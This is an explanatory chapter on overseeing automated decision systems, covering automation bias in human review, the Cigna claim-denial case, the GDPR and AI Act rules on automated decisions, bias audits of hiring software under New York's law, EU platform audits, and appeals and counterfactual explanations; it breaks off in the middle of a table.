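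A platform that stops ranking for engagement still has to choose what to promote, and that choice can be political. Facebook's employees disagreed about anger, which one of them called a "core human emotion". Another pointed out that posts expressing or provoking anger might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. A company that quietly demoted such posts could do as much harm as one that promoted insults. Regulators could guard against this without picking the weights themselves, by requiring a platform to publish its main weights and the results of the tests it already runs on them, and to name the executive who approved the weights.

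## Can a human reviewer keep an automated system in check?

A firm can have an employee check its software's decisions to refuse a loan, block a payment or remove a post, but nobody reviews the individual placements in a ranked feed. A reviewer can catch the software's mistakes, but only under conditions that are hard to meet when the software produces thousands of cases.

### What a reviewer needs

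A reviewer needs information the software did not use and enough time to consider it. The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the software without being penalized at work.

If an analyst reviewing a blocked payment sees only the fraud score and the transaction data behind it, she can do little more than repeat the software's calculation less consistently. If she called the customer, she might learn that he is buying a car. But a call takes several minutes, and she may skip it if her manager counts how many cases she closes in an hour.

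### Do reviewers simply agree with the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead an analyst to confirm a false alarm, or to miss fraud because the software did not flag it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring automation bias by counting how often people drop a correct answer after a machine gives them a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) took a similar approach to compare cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, so the risk depends partly on who does the reviewing. A bank could use the same order by hiding the software's score until the analyst has reached a view.

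People who review decisions for a living may be less prone to automation bias than study participants without expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. A bank's fraud analysts resemble the experts, but a quota can give them the same reason to hurry as workers paid by the task.

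The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A bank creates the same problem if an analyst can confirm a block with one click but must write a paragraph to lift it. Evidence on the effect of time pressure is more mixed, and the effect may depend on the task.

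### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

A human reviewer needs more than the authority to overrule an automated system to keep it in check. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with professionals who were free to ignore the software's advice. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The team used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, favoured men and Germans. The "fair" model excluded those two characteristics.

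Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. They earned more if the applicants they picked had performed well. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's advice and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without a model favoured women, but those with the generic model favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

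However, the professionals often ignored the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A discriminatory model can still shift the choices of reviewers who overrule good advice.

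The researchers deliberately gave the people in this experiment only the facts the models had, which may be why overruling the software did not help. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said they thought they were better than software at judging a person's particular situation, which the experiment had given them little chance to do. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A loan officer who does the same may let an unfair refusal stand even if nobody threatens a penalty.

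Better explanations may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made people's parole decisions fairer. But the generic model still influenced the bankers and recruiters, even though they saw how much each characteristic had counted towards a grade.

### Thirty-three seconds per flag

The fraud detector in the earlier base-rate example flags 10,890 payments, of which only 900 are fraudulent. If the bank has 100 hours of reviewers' time, or 360,000 seconds, each flag gets about 33 seconds. An analyst can read the transaction in that time but can't call the customer. The bank could use the same 100 hours differently:

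| Approach | Flags reviewed | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 10,890 | 33 seconds |
| Adopt the stricter threshold and review every flag | 1,599 | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| Review selected flags for ten minutes each | 600 | 10 minutes |

The stricter threshold misses more frauds, and selective review leaves more than 10,000 flags unchecked by a person. Spending ten minutes on every flag would take 1,815 hours.

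Those hours might be worth paying for. Suppose that careful reviewers release 80% of the legitimate payments and mistakenly release 10% of the frauds. The bank would then block 1,998 legitimate payments instead of 9,990, and still stop 810 of the 900 frauds it had flagged. Precision would rise from 8% to 29%. If the reviewers instead agreed with every flag, the bank would still block all 9,990 legitimate payments, yet it could truthfully tell customers that a person had checked each one.

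### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A person's signature on a decision may mean little, as a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows. In 2023 the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's list does not match the two, a company doctor signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

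According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, the same amount of time the imaginary bank had for 10,890 flags. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled. The scorecards don't prove that Cigna punished slow doctors, but doctors got no credit on them for finding a mistake.

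Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

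The 1.2 seconds in ProPublica's documents is the time for denials, so faster approvals do not explain it. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create the system, argued more convincingly that processing a denial by hand can cost a few hundred dollars, more than some of the claims are worth. That is a reason to automate small denials openly and make them easy to challenge, but it does not explain why a doctor should sign them.

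The courts have not settled who is right. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three plaintiffs' claims had not gone through PxDx, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence to rebut a Cigna medical officer's statement. Two other plaintiffs were still litigating in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the parties had not finished arguing over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

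A fuller review can overturn a refusal, as one of ProPublica's cases shows. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a man's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified because it had confirmed that he was deficient. Cigna eventually paid.

### Can a weak review be worse than none?

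Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, leading an agency to adopt software it might otherwise have rejected. When the software errs, the agency can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

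*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority can create "a false sense of legitimacy".

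Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. In a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) similarly proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails.

One reply to Green is that people can still review selected cases well. Researchers at the Berlin institute HIIG studied German consumer lending and found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a model may make an inaccurate prediction from the income history of an applicant who has just changed careers, but a loan officer can ask about the new job. Green's argument applies most strongly to a rule that requires a person to review every decision, whatever the workload, and less strongly to a bank that sends 600 difficult cases to trained staff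 and measures how often they correct the software.

Choosing which cases to review is difficult, though. If the software refers only the cases it flags as uncertain, reviewers never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Wells Fargo's tool overstated fees without flagging them as uncertain. A bank can catch some of these errors by also giving reviewers a random sample of ordinary decisions. It could plant a few known errors in the sample to test whether reviewers notice them.

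### When is a decision "solely" automated?

In EU law, the rules that apply to a decision can depend on whether a human reviews it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

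A firm might therefore add a reviewer who approves everything. But under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would be unlikely to meet that standard. However, the guidance sets no minimum review time or reversal rate, and Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of oversight.

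### The bureau that said the bank decides

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

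But the German court that heard her case found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The bank that refused the loan generally did not know the reasons for the score, and the credit bureau, which did know them, said it had not made the decision.

The German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered it in case C-634/21. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) applies three tests from Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the score significantly affected applicants because lenders nearly always followed it. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a lender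 "draws strongly" on it.

Under the ruling, a credit bureau can no longer avoid Article 22 by pointing to a bank employee who signs the refusal. If the employee nearly always follows the score, the bureau needs one of the legal exceptions and must give the applicant meaningful information about the logic it used. This closes a gap that left applicants without an explanation when the bureau refused to give one and the bank was unable to.

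The judges did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses almost all low scorers meets the test, but one that combines the score with income and rent, and lends to a third of low scorers, might or might not. They also did not say how the bureau and the bank should divide human review, given that SCHUFA's staff can correct a score but can't grant the loan. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

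### Article 14 and its postponement

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by specifying what a reviewer must be able to do. Its requirements for human oversight apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

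These duties give reviewers the authority to overrule the system, but only partly meet their other needs. A reviewer may understand a credit model and still lack independent information about the applicant. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or forbids a bank from rewarding speed, although a regulator could argue that 33 seconds is not adequate support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the law for focusing on developers, even though a deployer's working conditions can cause the bias. For example, telling an analyst about automation bias will not help much if she has 900 alerts to clear in a few days.

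The Act's high-risk rules do not cover all of these systems. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud are not high-risk, and money-laundering detectors ordinarily aren't either. Article 14 would therefore not apply to the fraud detector with 10,890 flags. The high-risk list also does not include content moderation or feed ranking.

The EU's duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A private lender that starts using a scoring system before the new date has to comply only if the system's design changes significantly after it. The lender could keep an old model running for years without meeting Article 14, though the GDPR would still apply.

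## What can an audit find, and what does it miss?

An audit is an assessment of a system against stated criteria by someone other than the team that runs it. An audit that compares many decisions can find that software turns down one group far more often than another. A reviewer who reads refusals one at a time may never notice this. Bank validators do something similar for credit models. New York City requires audits of hiring software, and the EU requires them of large social media platforms. In practice, an employer may have to reveal very little to comply with New York's law.

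### Who conducts the audit

A firm's own staff can examine a system most closely. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit for use before launch. Auditors from outside the development team set the scope, map who is building the system and whom it may affect, and collect documents such as descriptions of the training data. They then test the system and weigh the risks, and the firm may decide to abandon the system. Such an audit would probably have caught the college variable in Earnest's lending model. But internal auditors work for the firm whose product they may delay, and the firm can keep their report private.

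An outside auditor is more independent than an internal one, although the firm usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and agrees to the scope. A regulator is more independent than either and can demand records that no journalist could obtain, as New York's regulator did in the Apple Card case.

Journalists, academics and campaigners can audit a system without the firm's consent. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy has neglected these outsiders, who can ask questions that no firm would pay an auditor to ask.

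Outsiders can also get results. In 2018 two researchers tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of parliamentarians. The worst of the three programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about 35% of the time. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*, the three companies had cut their error rates for these women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Publicity from the first audit probably helped, but five companies are too few to prove that it caused the improvement.

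### What the auditor can see

An auditor's access matters as much as independence.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Study the posts or decisions that anyone can see | Refusals, removals and posts that never reached a feed |
| Test accounts | Create users who differ in one trait and compare their treatment | How many real users have the same experience |
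| Query access | Submit thousands of invented cases and compare the outputs | Rare triggers, and what the firm does with each output |
| Data and code | Recalculate real decisions and read the fixed rules | What managers knew and why they chose this design |
| Internal documents | Trace who approved the system and what earlier tests found | Whether the software matches its paperwork |

Anyone reading Earnest's code could have quickly spotted its rule against applicants without a green card, but an auditor with only query access would have found it only by submitting a test application from someone without one. Neither auditor could have learned from the code that employees were picking wrong reasons for refusals from a menu. To find those errors, an auditor would have had to compare the refusal letters with the decisions.

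*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that query access alone is too weak for a thorough audit. An auditor who can inspect a model's internal calculations can search directly for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing at them. The auditor can also use documents about how the developer trained and tested the model to decide where to look. Firms worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, but the paper points out that auditors could work in a secure facility or under a confidentiality agreement, as they do in other industries.

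### The four-fifths rule

Bias audits usually measure the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. US employment regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination. A low ratio isn't proof, because the employer may have a good reason for the difference.

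The gap also has to be too large to put down to chance. With 20 applicants in each group, approval rates of 60% and 45% mean 12 and 9 approvals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the same gap in rates.

The ratio of approval rates can make a serious gap look small. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

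Averaging across jobs can hide a gap completely. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse work, and another 1,000 from each apply for jobs in finance:

| Job | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 400 | 600 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in real software, as Bana explains in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). The study covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers tested each position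 separately, as US guidelines do, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed an adverse impact on Black applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with such an impact.

The results are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Still, the researchers had unusually good access: the vendor supplied its records but had no right to edit or veto the findings, and the team could rerun the models on people who had never applied for a given job. They also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten. This is more than chance would predict, and an auditor working for a single employer could not have discovered it.

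### How many clean tests are enough?

Auditors often look for rare failures as well as gaps between groups. Suppose an auditor sends *n* legitimate test payments through a bank's fraud detector and it blocks none of them. If the detector wrongly blocked a fraction *p* of legitimate payments, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

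After 3,000 tests with no wrongful block, the auditor can say that the detector probably blocks no more than one legitimate payment in 1,000. That still allows up to 100,000 wrongful blocks a year on 100 million payments. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests with no wrongful block. A computer can run that many overnight if it can also recognise a failure. If a person has to spend a minute judging each result, the work would take 50,000 hours.

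The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the payments the bank handles. Three thousand small variations on one customer's rent payment would show very little about other customers' payments.

Audits find common faults far more easily than rare ones. If a mistake affects one refusal in 20, a random sample of 60 refusals has about a 95% chance of including at least one example.

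### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary with impact ratios by sex and race, and notify candidates. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

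That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer owed one, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

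Employers also had good reason to hide bad results. An unfavourable audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than a fine for publishing nothing. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why. The federal part of this legal risk has probably shrunk, since the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact rules behind such cases, but private lawsuits remain a threat. Burrows (2026), who used to chair the agency that enforces those rules, criticises the administration's policy in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

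Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. Each audit reports many ratios, for each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

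The bigger problem was that 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. Suppose 100 Black applicants state their race and 45 of them advance, while 50% of white applicants do. The ratio is 0.90. If another 40 applicants who did not state their race were also Black, and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

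Some auditors did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Scores produced this way are not biased against anyone, but they reveal nothing about the hiring tool. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

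In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints would have missed most violations even if the hotline had worked, because applicants rarely know that software has screened them or that an audit should exist.

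The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who is interested in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Connecticut has drawn a different lesson from New York's experience. Its new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people of such tools but not to commission bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias testing in discrimination cases.

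### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of its auditors. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including their ranking systems, pose risks to areas such as elections, fundamental rights and children's health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An independent firm audits each platform's compliance every year and gives a positive or negative opinion. The platform must make any changes the auditor recommends or explain why it has not, and it must eventually publish the reports. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

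However, the platform writes the risk assessment and both chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services, but it gives auditors no number to check like an impact ratio. An auditor can establish that TikTok assessed its feed's effects on teenagers, but may still have trouble judging whether its response was "reasonable". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly criticizes American and European law for often leaving the meaning of "audit" vague.

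The Act also gives outsiders rights that American researchers lack. Qualifying researchers can study a platform's public data, and since October 2025 they have been able to apply through national regulators for internal data if they are studying a risk the Act covers. They could use the internal data to compare large groups of people with different feeds, which previously required a platform's cooperation.

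In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X had misled users with blue checkmarks that anyone could buy, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The last two violations concern X's openness to scrutiny, not any harm that scrutiny had uncovered. The case took two years, and the Commission's decision did not cover whether X's ranking system was dangerous.

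In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that infinite scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations made TikTok addictive. It said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night, and suggested changes such as effective screen breaks. TikTok rejected the findings and could still contest them before any final decision. TikTok had already been through more than one annual round of assessments and audits by then. If the Commission is right, those rounds did not fix a problem that the company's own usage data could have revealed.

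### Audits that change nothing

A weak audit can be worse than none if it reassures people without good reason. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". It describes a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly during a period when courts ruled against the company over its services.

Even a critical report may achieve little. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with 89 pages of findings, some of them scathing. The company promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals, and nobody could force it to adopt them all. In Bovens's terms, the auditors could question Facebook and pass judgement, but the company faced few consequences beyond bad publicity.

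An audit is easier to pass when the standard is vague. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five audits of software that American crime laboratories use to analyse mixed DNA samples. The standard is meant to make laboratories find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. All five audits could count as compliant, yet none of them set such limits. The standard often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" an issue, which they can do with little or no testing. Judges may nonetheless treat compliance as a sign that the evidence is reliable. Clear limits can also be useful in court. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

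A firm can also deceive its auditors. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them a fake version of the app with cars that did not exist. An honest mistake can be just as misleading. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. An Italian academic noticed the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. Auditors can protect themselves by checking what a firm gives them against records from real users or from accounts the firm doesn't know about.

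### Who should choose the auditor?

Factories in Gujarat, India, provide strong evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. The factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid the auditors from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors later earned more for being accurate. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories went on to pollute less.

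The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness. A regulator that assigned auditors to New York employers would still need to tell them whether to pool different jobs and how to handle applicants who had not stated their race.

Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, employed licensed accountants. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, and a similar body could redo a sample of algorithm audits. New York's Comptroller did this for 32 companies and found problems the city had missed.

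A public register would make such checks easier. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits on employers' websites, where new reports sometimes overwrote old ones. They recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in a standard format. The city could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short statement saying why. That would largely end null compliance, because a regulator could spot-check the statements.

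Outside auditors need legal protection more than accreditation. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, saying it was protecting users' privacy. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court had considered researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake accounts. It ruled that merely breaking the sites' terms of service would not be a crime under the federal hacking law. But a website can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Congress could protect researchers who handle personal data carefully from such lawsuits and still let platforms act against people who steal data under the pretext of research.

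## Can the affected person find out why and get the decision reversed?

An audit may show that a lender's software refuses too many people, but someone it wrongly refused still has no loan. She needs an appeal, in which the lender reconsiders the decision and reverses it if it was wrong. An appeal has several steps and can fail at any of them.

| Step | What the person needs | An example of failure |
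|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn of the decision | Nobody hears that a feed has ranked their post four-hundredth |
| Reasons | The true grounds | Earnest's staff chose reasons from a menu that omitted some of the real ones |
| Evidence | The data behind the decision, and a way to add to it | A complaint form has no room for an explanation |
| New decision-maker | Someone with the authority to disagree | A second moderator glances at the same picture for a few seconds |
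| Reversal | An outcome that the firm carries out | A platform ignores an outside ruling |
| Correction of the system | A repair that also helps people who did not appeal | Meta left a cartoon in its matching bank after 98% of appeals over it succeeded |

Most legal reforms have focused on giving people reasons for decisions. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that reasons achieve little without evidence. A woman who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows why the lender refused her but can't check whether the score is right.

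### What American lenders must explain

The adverse action notice, in which a US lender gives its reasons for refusing credit, dates from the 1970s. Under Regulation B, the lender usually has 30 days after receiving a complete application to respond. It can state its main reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its minimum score.

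A model that combines hundreds of variables does not produce a short list of reasons for its decision, so lenders often create one by estimating how much each variable lowered the applicant's score compared with a reference applicant. The reasons can change depending on the reference chosen. An applicant's main problem may be low income when she is compared with the average applicant, but card debt when she is compared with people who only just passed.

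FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* describes an earlier CFPB ruling that lenders must still give reasons for their decisions when they use a model bought from someone else. The CFPB withdrew a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from guidance. The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B didn't change that duty either. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the rule's other changes, which concern special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and discouraging people from applying.

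The Act does not require the lender to reconsider after sending the notice. The applicant can ask a credit bureau to correct a mistake in her file and then apply again, but this won't help if the error is in the lender's own calculation, as it was at Wells Fargo.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. An Austrian court ruled that the firm had not given her this information or properly explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing the ruling was unsure what the firm should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

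In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A copy of the algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the firm must also explain any discrepancy between the result it gave her and the one it used.

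The ruling also limits firms' use of trade secrets as an excuse to withhold information. A firm must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a rule. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that refused to reveal its factors, could no longer decide by itself whether to withhold them.

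The contract was worth €120 a year, and few people would go through several courts for that. The ruling will help other customers mainly if credit bureaus improve their standard explanations without waiting for each person to sue.

### Contesting a decision under EU law

The GDPR lets people contest many solely automated decisions, but it doesn't say what would make a challenge succeed or require the reviewer to be independent of whoever runs the software. Stewart calls this problem a forum without standards. A bank could therefore offer a review that almost never changes a decision.

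These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's article on automated decisions as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a firm could argue that a contract requires an automated decision even if a person could have made it. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later the European Parliament still had no position, Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The existing rights remain in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

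Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, such as the bank that used a credit score. The bank must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the bank's decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when an employee made the final choice, so a bank can't avoid it by having someone approve the system's output. But it covers only significant decisions based on systems the Act classes as high-risk, which leaves out content moderation and most fraud detection. It also gives no right to have the decision reversed. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, a lender could argue that applicants can't use Article 86 before then.

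### The smallest change that would reverse the outcome

A firm can tell someone what would have changed a decision without revealing how its model works. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed searching for the smallest change to a person's data that would flip the outcome. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, the software looks for alternative data *x′* that

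minimises the distance between *x* and *x′*, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ the threshold.

Suppose an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 94% and the bank requires 95%. In this simplified model, any one of three changes would raise her predicted chance to 95%.

| Change | Amount needed | Typical variation among applicants | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
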